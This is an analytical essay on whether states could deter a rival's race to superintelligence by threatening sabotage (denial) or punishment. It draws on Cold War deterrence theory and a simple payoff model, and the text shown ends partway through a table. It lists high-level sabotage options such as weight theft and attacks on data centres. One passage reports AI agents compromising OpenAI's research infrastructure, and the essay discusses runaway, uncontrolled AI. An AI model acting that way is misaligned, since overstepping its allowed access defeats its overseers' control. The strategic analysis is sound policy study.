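# Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment for AI projects

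## Why a state might want to stop a rival's AI project

Deterrence means persuading another party not to start something by making it look worse than holding back. Governments have long used it against invasion and nuclear attack. Since 2025, a small group of writers on security and AI has asked whether it could also stop a state from making a concentrated attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before its rivals can respond. In this debate, the state attempting this is the racing state, and the state threatening it is the deterring state. The deterring state can threaten that the project will fail (denial) or that the racing state will suffer harm that outweighs the benefits of success (punishment). A government's reasons for considering either threat depend on what the rival's project involves and what the government could fear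 from it.

### The parts of an AI project

A frontier AI project, which aims to build the most capable models of its day, needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Developers install them in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Researchers write the algorithms, the methods by which a computer learns from data, and the chips run them over enormous collections of text, code and other material. This training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who copies that file and has enough chips to run it has the model.

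AI projects spend most of their money on compute, meaning chips and the electricity that runs them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that started the present debate, cites analyses that find a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

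Of these parts, data centres are the easiest for an outsider to reach. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the earlier paper, point out that the largest ones are so big and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily hide them underground from conventional attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long as normal and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax", so a well-resourced intelligence service could probably steal the weights. A spy needs only one unknown flaw in researchers' phones or workplace chat software to get in.

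A rival can steal an algorithm but can hardly take it away from its developers. Damaging one training run also leaves the chips free for the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company uses AI in its own research, describes a comparable case. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the compute going to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute. Although this was not an attack, a saboteur who spoils a single run should expect the compute to be reassigned in a similar way.

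### Recursion and decisive advantage

States would worry less about a rival's superintelligence if the technology arrived slowly and everywhere at once. The fear of a sudden lead comes mostly from intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. In a rough calculation, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which in theory would supply the labour of a million researchers. They then assume an overall speed-up of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. This lower figure leaves a lot of room for delays that extra researchers cannot shorten, such as experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI says compute is one such limit on its own work and expects that it may matter more as other limits fall away.

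No one knows how long a recursion would take to reach superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which would leave rivals time to notice and act. Rivals would not have enough time if the recursion finished in days.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that rivals can no longer resist the leader militarily or economically. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks their power and water systems, but their nuclear weapons would still deter the worst attacks. With a "strategic monopoly", their nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers meant to survive a first strike, or make missile defence good enough to stop the surviving missiles. Whether any lead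 in AI could do this to a nuclear power is disputed. The size of the lead matters more than the date on which a state reaches a particular threshold. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the literature, notes that a state that reached superintelligence a week before its rival would not automatically gain supremacy.

### A rival that wins and a rival that loses control

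The first fear is that the rival's project will succeed. The rival could then impose its will, and its earlier promises would offer little assurance, because the usual pressures that hold states to their promises would no longer work on it. Delaney writes that the Chinese government might expect an American success either to remove the Communist Party from power entirely or to end China's status as a great power. Similar fears have pushed people toward extreme measures before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

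The second fear is that the racing state builds a superintelligence it cannot control. An ally's runaway system would be as dangerous as an enemy's, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies of a state that began a recursion to be gravely concerned. A race also makes governments more willing to take risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials who feared losing an AI race might accept a chance of catastrophe above ten per cent.

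Developers' own statements give this fear some support. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. It also disclosed that it had temporarily shut down part of its training system in July after discovering that its own AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

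A government that worries only about losing to a rival can respond by speeding up its own project. One that worries about loss of control gains nothing from this, because a second hurried project adds a second chance of disaster. It would do better to get everyone to stop. Most governments that took superintelligence seriously would presumably have some of both worries.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

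*Superintelligence Strategy* combines the two fears into a prediction. If a rival races toward dominance and keeps control of its AI, other states' survival is at risk; if it loses control, their survival is at risk as well. They will therefore disable the project before it finishes. Each great power, knowing this, should expect the same treatment and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they set out a ladder of actions that a worried state could climb:

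1. Espionage against a developer's staff, devices, offices and internal messages.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers steal weights, tamper with data or quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which the paper considers probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centres at once and threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

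The paper makes a factual claim and a recommendation, which readers have sometimes confused. It claims that this stand-off already exists, because sabotage costs less than protection and states need only recognise the situation, without a treaty. It recommends that states keep the stand-off stable by making the escalation ladder clear to one another, building data centres far from cities, not fortifying them, and allowing inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The stand-off is meant to last for some years, not decades, until states can verify one another's restraint by better means.

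Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence to three alternatives. The first, leaving AI unregulated, would in their view give anyone access to dangerous capabilities. They think the second, a voluntary pause, would collapse because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could check compliance. The third is a single state project to win outright, like the "Manhattan Project" proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to the US Congress. They expect that China would see such a project by satellite and act before it finished.

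The factual claim holds in the American case only if China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China then takes action that sets American AI back by at least six months, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the probability of the first condition at about 70 per cent, and of each later one at about 60 per cent if the earlier ones are met. The probability of all three is therefore roughly a quarter. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, not based on data, but they show that a conclusion can be fairly unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible.

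MAIM's name recalls nuclear retaliation, which is deterrence by punishment because the attacker suffers for what it has done. Most of the ladder relies on denial, making the AI project fail. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say that MAIM rests on pre-emption, so it needs no retaliation and doesn't even require the victim to know who carried out the sabotage. The top rung, however, threatens assets unrelated to AI, which is punishment. Critics at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, have asked whether the prospect of losing a project can deter a state if holding back also means going without it.

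### How far AI had come by late 2026

Intelligence recursion was hypothetical when the paper appeared in March 2025, and it still has not happened. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have reached it, but AI systems now do a substantial share of the work that would lead to it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. At that point, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent labour for every day they worked themselves, though people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI also said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

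According to OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They did well at monitoring training runs but failed three times out of four at writing the complex code that serves a finished model.

The best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and it tentatively credited AI with some 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimates range from 1.1 times, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, with a figure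 of 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

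American models are ahead of Chinese ones, but the size of the lead depends on the test. In early December, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng, compared scores on a widely used index of model ability. The leading American model scored 65, while the best Chinese one scored 47 and came twelfth. The commentary also cites a figure from the research group Epoch AI, which put the average Chinese lag over recent years at about seven months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. The December gap is larger partly because the index changed at the end of October and now gives more weight to real software engineering and scientific research. The best Chinese model had ranked fourth on the old version. The newer test is probably the better guide to who might reach a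 recursion first, because a recursion would use the skills it emphasises.

A seven-month lead is short in ordinary technological competition, but at the tenfold speed of the earlier example it would be worth nearly six years of progress if the leader began a recursion and the follower could neither copy the results nor start its own. 祁 sees some early signs of this, as American firms use their best models to build the next ones while trying to stop Chinese firms from training on those models' outputs. However, 祁 adds that there is not yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed.

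### Who would be deterring whom

Nearly every version of the argument involves the United States and China. China usually makes the threat because it is behind, though the roles could be reversed. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to turn to sabotage because it has no real prospect of competing.

In the United States, companies rather than the government run AI projects. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of capable developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Even the food-delivery company Meituan has trained a strong model, entirely on Chinese chips. Gul makes the commercial point that China has no single point of failure, but it also applies to sabotage, because a state that wanted to halt Chinese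 AI would have many more targets to find.

Private control of American AI projects complicates any Chinese threat against them. American proposals for restraint have come partly from the firms. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Most strategic writing nevertheless treats the United States as one decision-maker. Delaney defends this as a simplification because Washington would probably take a more active role once attacks on American projects began. Until then, a Chinese threat to the US government would slow an American project only if the government was able and willing to restrain the company that runs it.

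## The two kinds of deterrent threat

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in a 1959 paper, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and developed the distinction in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). He was writing about how to keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe. Writers on AI have adopted his terms, although a threat to sabotage a data centre works rather differently from an army defending a border.

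### NATO's problem in the 1950s

NATO, the alliance between the United States and its European partners, had much weaker ground forces than the Soviet Union. The United States made up the difference with nuclear weapons. In a January 1954 speech, the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which it would answer a large Soviet invasion with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union itself. The speech drew heavy criticism, according to *Massive Retaliation* (1972), an article in the military journal Parameters. But Yamashita writes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that there was little reason at first to doubt that the United States would carry out the threat, because the Soviet Union could not yet strike the American mainland.

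After 1955 the Soviet Union deployed bombers that could reach the United States, and in October 1957 it launched the Sputnik satellite. An American president who used nuclear weapons to save Western Europe would now risk losing American cities, and Europeans began to wonder whether any president would "sacrifice New York for Paris". Michael Mazarr of RAND discusses this problem in *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), reprinted in Osinga and Sweijs's collection *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021). An aggressor may doubt that a state will fight for someone else's territory, even if it is almost certain that the state will fight for its own.

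Snyder began by distinguishing deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's ability to do harm. For most of history the same weapons served both purposes. The long-range bomber and then the nuclear weapon changed this, as Kirkus Reviews noted in its summary of Snyder's book. A fleet of nuclear bombers might deter a government from invading, but it was poorly suited to holding a town. Governments therefore had to decide how much to spend on each task.

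In Snyder's original sense, deterrence by denial relies on the ability to stop an enemy from taking territory, such as by keeping an army in West Germany strong enough to halt a Soviet advance. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation. The example was American strategic air power, which could devastate the Soviet Union even if the Soviet army had already taken what it wanted. Later writers have extended both terms well beyond territory and nuclear weapons. Mazarr, for instance, counts severe economic sanctions as punishment.

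Snyder did not think that the American troops in Europe could defend it against a Soviet attack. They were there partly to deter one by making nuclear retaliation more believable. An attack would have to kill Americans, which would put American prestige at stake. It would also have to be large, so Moscow could not seize a piece of territory overnight as a fait accompli.

In Yamashita's account of the theory, however, expanding NATO's ground forces to about 40 divisions would strengthen the nuclear threat, but expanding them much further would weaken it, because a very large conventional army would suggest that the United States hoped to avoid using nuclear weapons. A long conventional war would have a similar effect by giving leaders time to grow wary. European governments had a similar worry in the 1960s, when the United States asked them to enlarge their armies under a new strategy of "flexible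 response", in which NATO would first meet a conventional attack with conventional forces. NATO took more than five years to agree to the strategy.

### Brute force and the power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted brute force with the power to hurt. A state uses brute force when it takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants, and it succeeds if it is strong enough. Hurting people gains nothing directly and is useful only if someone changes their behaviour to avoid being hurt.

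Brute force works when a state uses it, while the power to hurt works best when the state holds it in reserve. Prison can work in either way. A prison system meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by locking up a lot of them, but if the aim is to frighten people out of committing crimes, it succeeds when few people need locking up.

The two kinds of threat also respond differently to an enemy's strength. Opposing armies can cancel each other out, but one country's suffering does not reduce the other's. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict the most harm on the enemy's population. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so even a country that was losing a war could inflict terrible damage on the winner.

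A threat of punishment is a threat to hurt the target, made conditional on what the target does. A target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. Whoever threatens punishment must also know what the target values and fears, whereas denial requires knowing how the target plans to succeed and what would stop it.

Schelling grouped defence with brute force and deterrence with the power to hurt. Snyder's idea of denial does not fit this division, because the ability to defend by brute force can also deter. An enemy that sees an army able to repel its invasion may decide not to invade.

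### Evidence from conventional wars

Scholars of nuclear deterrence had few cases to study, since governments rarely made explicit nuclear threats. Conventional deterrence offered many more, going back well before 1945, as Lawrence Freedman points out in Osinga and Sweijs's collection. In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), one of the main works on the subject, John Mearsheimer argued that governments considering an attack care most about whether they can win quickly and with few losses. Deterrence tends to fail when the attacker expects a blitzkrieg, in which armoured forces break through and the defence collapses, and to hold when the attacker expects a long war of attrition.

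This makes denial somewhat easier, because the defender does not have to be sure of winning. *Conventional Deterrence Redux* (Mueller, 2018) similarly describes the task as convincing potential aggressors that they cannot reach their goals without substantial losses.

The balance of forces is still a poor guide to who attacks whom. Mazarr notes that the Soviet Union could have seized Norway at almost any point in the Cold War but never did, because of the wider consequences. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite being weaker, because its leaders believed the alternative was national ruin and convinced themselves they could win. A government that believed losing an AI race meant national ruin would be hard to deter by either denial or punishment.

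The best-known comparison of the two methods in use is *Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996), which covers every strategic air campaign from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, 40 cases by the count in Pape's later article *Hammer and Anvil* (2022). Pape argued that, at least in conventional wars, bombing makes a government concede by making its military strategy fail, rather than by hurting civilians, as was usually thought. Denial was the most common route to success, and punishment was "rarely, if ever" effective.

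Vietnam is Pape's clearest illustration. Between 1965 and 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam heavily without getting it to end the insurgency in the South. In 1972 a similar campaign helped bring the North to the negotiating table and halted its offensive operations for several years. The 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, so greater suffering cannot explain the result. The difference was that North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla warfare, which bombing could hardly affect, to a conventional invasion whose troops and supplies made good targets.

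Pape argued that even when denial succeeds, it usually takes nearly as long and uses nearly as many resources as fighting the war to the end.

Critics have mostly objected to Pape's categories. In *'Bombing to Win' at 25* (2021), Heather Venable and Sebastian Lukasik, historians at the US Air Force's staff college, agree that punishing civilians is unlikely to work, but they find the division into types of bombing too mechanical. Planners in the Gulf War, for instance, targeted Iraq's electricity supply mainly to disable air defences and communications, but they accepted the effects on civilians, so it is hard to say how much of the campaign was denial and how much was punishment.

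Venable and Lukasik also disagree with Pape about Kosovo. In 1999 NATO's attacks on Serbian forces there did little to stop the expulsion of Kosovo's Albanians. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, became more willing to negotiate only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia, and Venable and Lukasik think the threat to the country's infrastructure helped persuade him. Pape concedes that this may be the one case in a century where punishment had an effect, but he gives more weight to the fear of a ground invasion, for which NATO had placed over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. Serbia was also under diplomatic and economic pressure, so the case is limited evidence for either view.

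The record of denial is also disputed. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, a critical essay on Pape's book of the same name, counts the Second World War as a failure for denial in both Europe and the Pacific because Germany and Japan surrendered only after decisive defeats. Pape agrees about Germany but lists Japan among the states that conceded.

A bigger difficulty in applying this evidence to deterrence is that Pape was studying what Schelling called compellence, the use of threats to make another party stop or reverse something it is already doing. Pape warns that compellence is harder than deterrence and follows different rules. A list of bombing campaigns also leaves out every threat of punishment that worked before a bomb fell. Schelling's example is Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards because the threat of violence was enough to make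 it submit. Pape's evidence is strong on whether conventional bombing of civilians will make a government give up during a war, but much weaker on whether the prospect of punishment might have kept that government from starting one.

### Why denial is often thought more reliable

Mazarr's review finds that most of the classic studies treat denial as more dependable than punishment. The main reason is that a state normally builds its means of denial before a crisis, and they then work more or less unconditionally. An invader who crosses a defended border meets resistance without anyone having to make a new political decision. A threat of punishment is conditional, so the deterring state must still decide whether to carry it out after the enemy acts, possibly when it has already lost what it wanted to protect.

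By then, carrying out the threat may bring the threatening state only further losses. The target can foresee this, and so may not believe the threat. This is the problem of credibility, which means the target's belief that the threatening state is both able and willing to act. With punishment, the target usually doubts the state's willingness.

States have tried to get around the problem by making it harder for themselves to back down. They sign treaties, stake their prestige on public promises and station troops where an attack would kill them. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) distinguishes these "tripwire" troops, which are meant to trigger retaliation, from denial forces, which are meant to stop the attacker. But governments rarely bind themselves completely. Even Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, perhaps the strongest such US promise, commits each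 ally only to "such action as it deems necessary".

Punishment also requires a clear offence and a known offender. A rival can advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war, a tactic known as "salami slicing". The defender must then either overreact to a minor step or gradually lose ground. In cyberspace, it may not know whom to punish, whereas a well-protected computer system resists intruders whoever they are. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) adds that a state can display its defences in exercises and demonstrations, but has no comparable way to show its willingness to retaliate.

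If deterrence fails, a state can still use its means of denial to fight. A state that can only punish must let the enemy decide how much more harm to accept.

Denial has its own weakness, because the enemy may doubt that it will work. *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?* (Wirtz 2018) calls conventional threats "contestable" because battles are hard to predict. An attacker may believe, perhaps correctly, that it has found a way round the defence, but few governments could persuade themselves that they had a way round a nuclear attack. Snyder also noted that an enemy can see a local force's weakness as plainly as its strength, while nuclear retaliation, however uncertain, is always possible.

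In Snyder's comparison, as Yamashita describes it, a threat of denial is more likely to be carried out and an attacker can more easily estimate the losses it would cause, but punishment would do far more damage. A small chance of an enormous loss can deter as well as a near certainty of a modest one. Alexander George, another theorist of the period, later expressed this trade-off as a formula.

### Where the two kinds overlap

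Snyder accepted that there was no "absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment. A strong defence hurts the attacker even if it fails to stop the attack. The American Interest treats this harm as part of how denial works, and also counts making a country hard to hold after an invasion as denial. Its examples are sixteenth-century Switzerland and twentieth-century Finland, which made it known that they would be miserable places to occupy. An invader would have to expect both greater losses and a smaller prize.

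The same act can also look different to different people. Schelling observed that when Germany bombed London in 1940, ordinary Londoners experienced pain and fear, while Churchill's government, which a few casualties were not going to coerce, saw the raids as a drain on efficiency because they damaged transport and kept people from work.

An attack on an AI project would also combine the two. Suppose a state destroyed a rival's largest data centre during a training run. The attack would delay the project, which is denial. It would also destroy chips that served hospitals, banks and other businesses, and it might kill staff. These losses fall outside the project, so they count as punishment. Which of the two deterred the rival would depend on what it expected to happen after an attack. If it thought it could rebuild within months and still win the race, the prospect of delay would do little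 to deter it, though the other losses still might.

The example also shows a difference between denying a rival territory and denying it a technology. NATO's troops in West Germany were already in the invader's path. A rival's data centres are on its own soil, so disabling them requires another state to decide to attack. Export controls that already keep advanced chips from a rival are closer to Snyder's model, since they keep working without a new decision. Sabotage denies the rival the technology, but the threat of sabotage is conditional, like the threat of punishment. Pre-emption may need no retaliation, but it needs a government willing to strike first. The rival may doubt that the government would do so, especially if the rival's own nuclear forces could still hit back.

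## How each threat changes the decision to race

How much a threat deters depends partly on what the rival would gain by ignoring it. A government deciding whether to race toward superintelligence has to compare an uncertain project with the alternative of holding back, and a single inequality can express that comparison. The state races if

pV − K − qF > S

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is the value of success, and K is the cost of the project. q is the chance that another state punishes the racing state, and F is the harm the punishment would do. S is the value of holding back.

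The left side is the expected value of racing, which is the state's average gain, after costs, if it could take the same gamble many times. Every term is the racing government's own estimate, so a threat it does not believe has no effect. Zero is the position of a state whose project has failed, before counting the cost of trying, so S measures how much better it is to hold back than to end up with a failed project.

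Denial, such as sabotage or the withholding of chips, lowers p. Payoff denial lets the project succeed but reduces what success brings, which lowers V. Punishment raises qF. Assurance, the promise that a complying state will not suffer harm anyway, raises S.

### A worked example

Suppose success is worth 100 in some arbitrary unit, holding back is worth 20, and the project costs 5 and has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55, which is 35 more than holding back.

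A deterring state that relies on denial alone must push p below 0.25, since 0.25 × 100 − 5 = 20. If it relies on punishment alone, qF must exceed 35. If the rival is certain it will be punished, the harm must exceed 35 units. If the rival sees only a one in ten chance of punishment, the harm must exceed 350. The effects of the two threats add up. If sabotage brings p down to 0.4, racing is worth 35, and the expected harm from punishment then only has to exceed 15.

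Now suppose that success would be worth 1,000, because the winner could expect a decisive advantage, and nothing else changes.

| Method, used alone | What it must achieve if V = 100 | What it must achieve if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | p below 0.25 | p below 0.025 |
| Payoff denial | V below about 42 | V below about 42 |
| Punishment | qF above 35 | qF above 575 |
| Assurance | S above 55 | S above 595 |

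With the larger prize, both main threats have to be much stronger to deter a government from racing. Expected punishment has to be more than 16 times as heavy. Denial has to make the project fail more than 39 times out of 40, where three times out of four was enough before. Under denial, a small difference in the estimated odds can also change the decision. A government would hold back if it put its chance of success at 2 per cent, but would race if it put it at 4 per cent. Payoff denial has to remove about 96 per cent of the prize instead of 58 per cent.

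A deterring state also has to pay for its threats. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, asks how a state should divide a limited military budget between denial and punishment. The possible aggressor in the model makes much the same comparison as the racing state here. A small investment in denial achieves almost nothing, because a much weaker army loses anyway. The effect of denial rises steeply as the two sides approach equal strength, then levels off once the defender is clearly stronger. Each unit of punishment, by contrast, adds the same amount of harm. A weak defender should therefore spend its whole budget on punishment, a defender of similar strength should spend it all on denial, and a much stronger one should buy both. In Nakao's numerical example, where the aggressor has forces of 2, the defender should switch from punishment to denial at a budget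 of 1.51, and from denial alone to a mix of both at 2.86.

Denial of an AI project could well follow a similar curve. A saboteur who can disable one data centre out of twenty hardly changes p, so a state with little reach into its rival's infrastructure might do better to threaten punishment instead. But Nakao assumes that the defender always carries out the punishment, which removes the usual reason for doubting such a threat. Sabotage also differs from a battle between armies in that a weaker state might achieve a good deal of denial with few resources if it found one serious flaw in a developer's software.

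### The objection that stopping is no better than sabotage

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting would carry "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, because the state loses its programme either way. On this argument, the state has little reason to stop voluntarily.

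The objection amounts to setting S = 0. If nobody threatens punishment either, the state races whenever pV exceeds K, which means whenever p exceeds K/V. In the example with V = 100 and K = 5, it races if its chance of success is above 5 per cent. With V = 1,000, the threshold falls to half a per cent, so the deterring state would have to make the project fail at least 199 times out of 200. If trying cost nothing, any chance of success would be enough, so denial can deter only if trying is costly or restraint is worth something.

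Mueller makes the same point about the reverse problem of deterring attacks on AI projects, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Denial works well against conventional invasions partly because invasions are always expensive. Some attacks on AI projects would cost very little, so an attacker may try one even with a minuscule chance of success.

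A frontier AI project is expensive, but K includes only what the state has yet to spend. Once the state has built the data centres and hired the researchers, the remaining cost may be small compared with the prize, so a threat of denial has more effect before construction than after it.

The objection is weaker if a state can stop the dangerous part of its programme and keep the rest. A government that gave up intelligence recursion could still have its chips, its researchers and a profitable AI industry, whereas it might lose all of these if its data centres were attacked. S would then be well above zero. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose depend on a clear line between the dangerous part and the rest. If no such line exists, because the same models and chips serve both purposes, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr are close to right.

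### Conditions for a working threat

David Abecassis doubts that anyone can draw the line. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from Mazarr's earlier work:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, the point at which the threat applies.
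2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the rival's possible net gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

The inequality compares cost with gain, and p and q reflect the rival's beliefs about the deterring state's ability and will. It takes the red line for granted. A deterring state that fails to notice a project in time can neither sabotage nor punish it, however severe its threats.

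Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's biggest problem. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that trains a model to program better has probably also trained one that is better at AI research, whether or not it meant to. Developers often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service has less information than they do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs something like inspections before it can know when to carry out the threat. To get inspections without that knowledge, it would have to threaten assets that have no clear link to dangerous AI.

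Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, while a national blackout is sudden and obvious to everyone.

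### From delay to punishment

Abecassis also expects sabotage to slow a determined project without stopping it, partly because developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the damage. A delay changes the calculation much less than a failure does. In the first example, racing loses its whole advantage if sabotage cuts the chance of success to 25 per cent. But if the state can rebuild and try up to three times, with a 25 per cent chance each time, its chance of eventually succeeding is about 58 per cent, almost what it was without sabotage. Racing is then worth about 46 after subtracting the expected cost of the attempts, compared with 20 for holding back.

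This assumes that the prize, V, keeps its value until the state succeeds. If rivals use the delay to catch up, V shrinks, and sabotage works partly as payoff denial. Delay is therefore more useful to a deterring state that is close behind than to one with no hope of catching up.

Abecassis thinks delay alone is too weak to deter a state that expects either world dominance or subjugation. The deterring state would also have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI or even general hostilities. In the example with V = 1,000, if sabotage can reduce p only to 0.4, expected punishment must still exceed 375. A strategy that begins with sabotaging training runs could therefore end up depending on threats of punishment, which are more dangerous. Abecassis would rather draw the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders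 can monitor these more easily, and denial would be more likely to work, but some of AI's benefits would be delayed.

### Threats against a state that races anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they fail to prevent superintelligence. They argue that if a rival were determined to race at any cost, other states could still encourage it to choose safer methods by directing their threats at the most dangerous ones, above all intelligence recursion.

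Suppose the state in the example can choose between recursion, with a 60 per cent chance of success, and slower research under human direction, with a 40 per cent chance. If V is 100 and K is 5 for both, recursion is worth 55 and the slower method 35. Other states then threaten to sabotage recursion only, which cuts its chance of success to 30 per cent and its value to 25. Holding back is worth 20, so the state still prefers to race, but it now does best by the slower method. The deterring states need only push p for recursion below 0.4 to steer the state away from it, whereas they would have to push p below 0.25 to stop recursion by denial if the state had no other way to race.

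Threats can also slow a racing state by making it spend money on protection. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that this leaves less for research even if no attack comes. The spending raises K in the inequality, but protection that works also restores p, so the state may gain overall. If spending another 10 brings its chance of success back from 30 to 60 per cent, its net gain is 20 when V is 100 and 290 when V is 1,000.

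Finally, they argue that a state reveals hostile intentions if it fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate despite several rounds of escalation. They say its rivals could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". I think this is the weakest part of the reply, because a government that merely feared an attack would fortify its data centres too.

Steering also depends on whether outsiders can tell recursion from ordinary research that uses a lot of AI help. A threat may even make the racing state hurry, because a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it, as Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect a state to race at all costs against the response they describe. Their fallback argument is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that deterrence will prevent a dash.

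### The incentive to race when nobody threatens

A threat deters racing only if it outweighs the existing incentive to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models this incentive for two identical countries that both want artificial general intelligence (AGI). The study defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

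Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as loss of control or a war between great powers.

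A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning and loses c. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, which makes the gain 24. The payoffs to one country are then:

| Its own pace | Its rival's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
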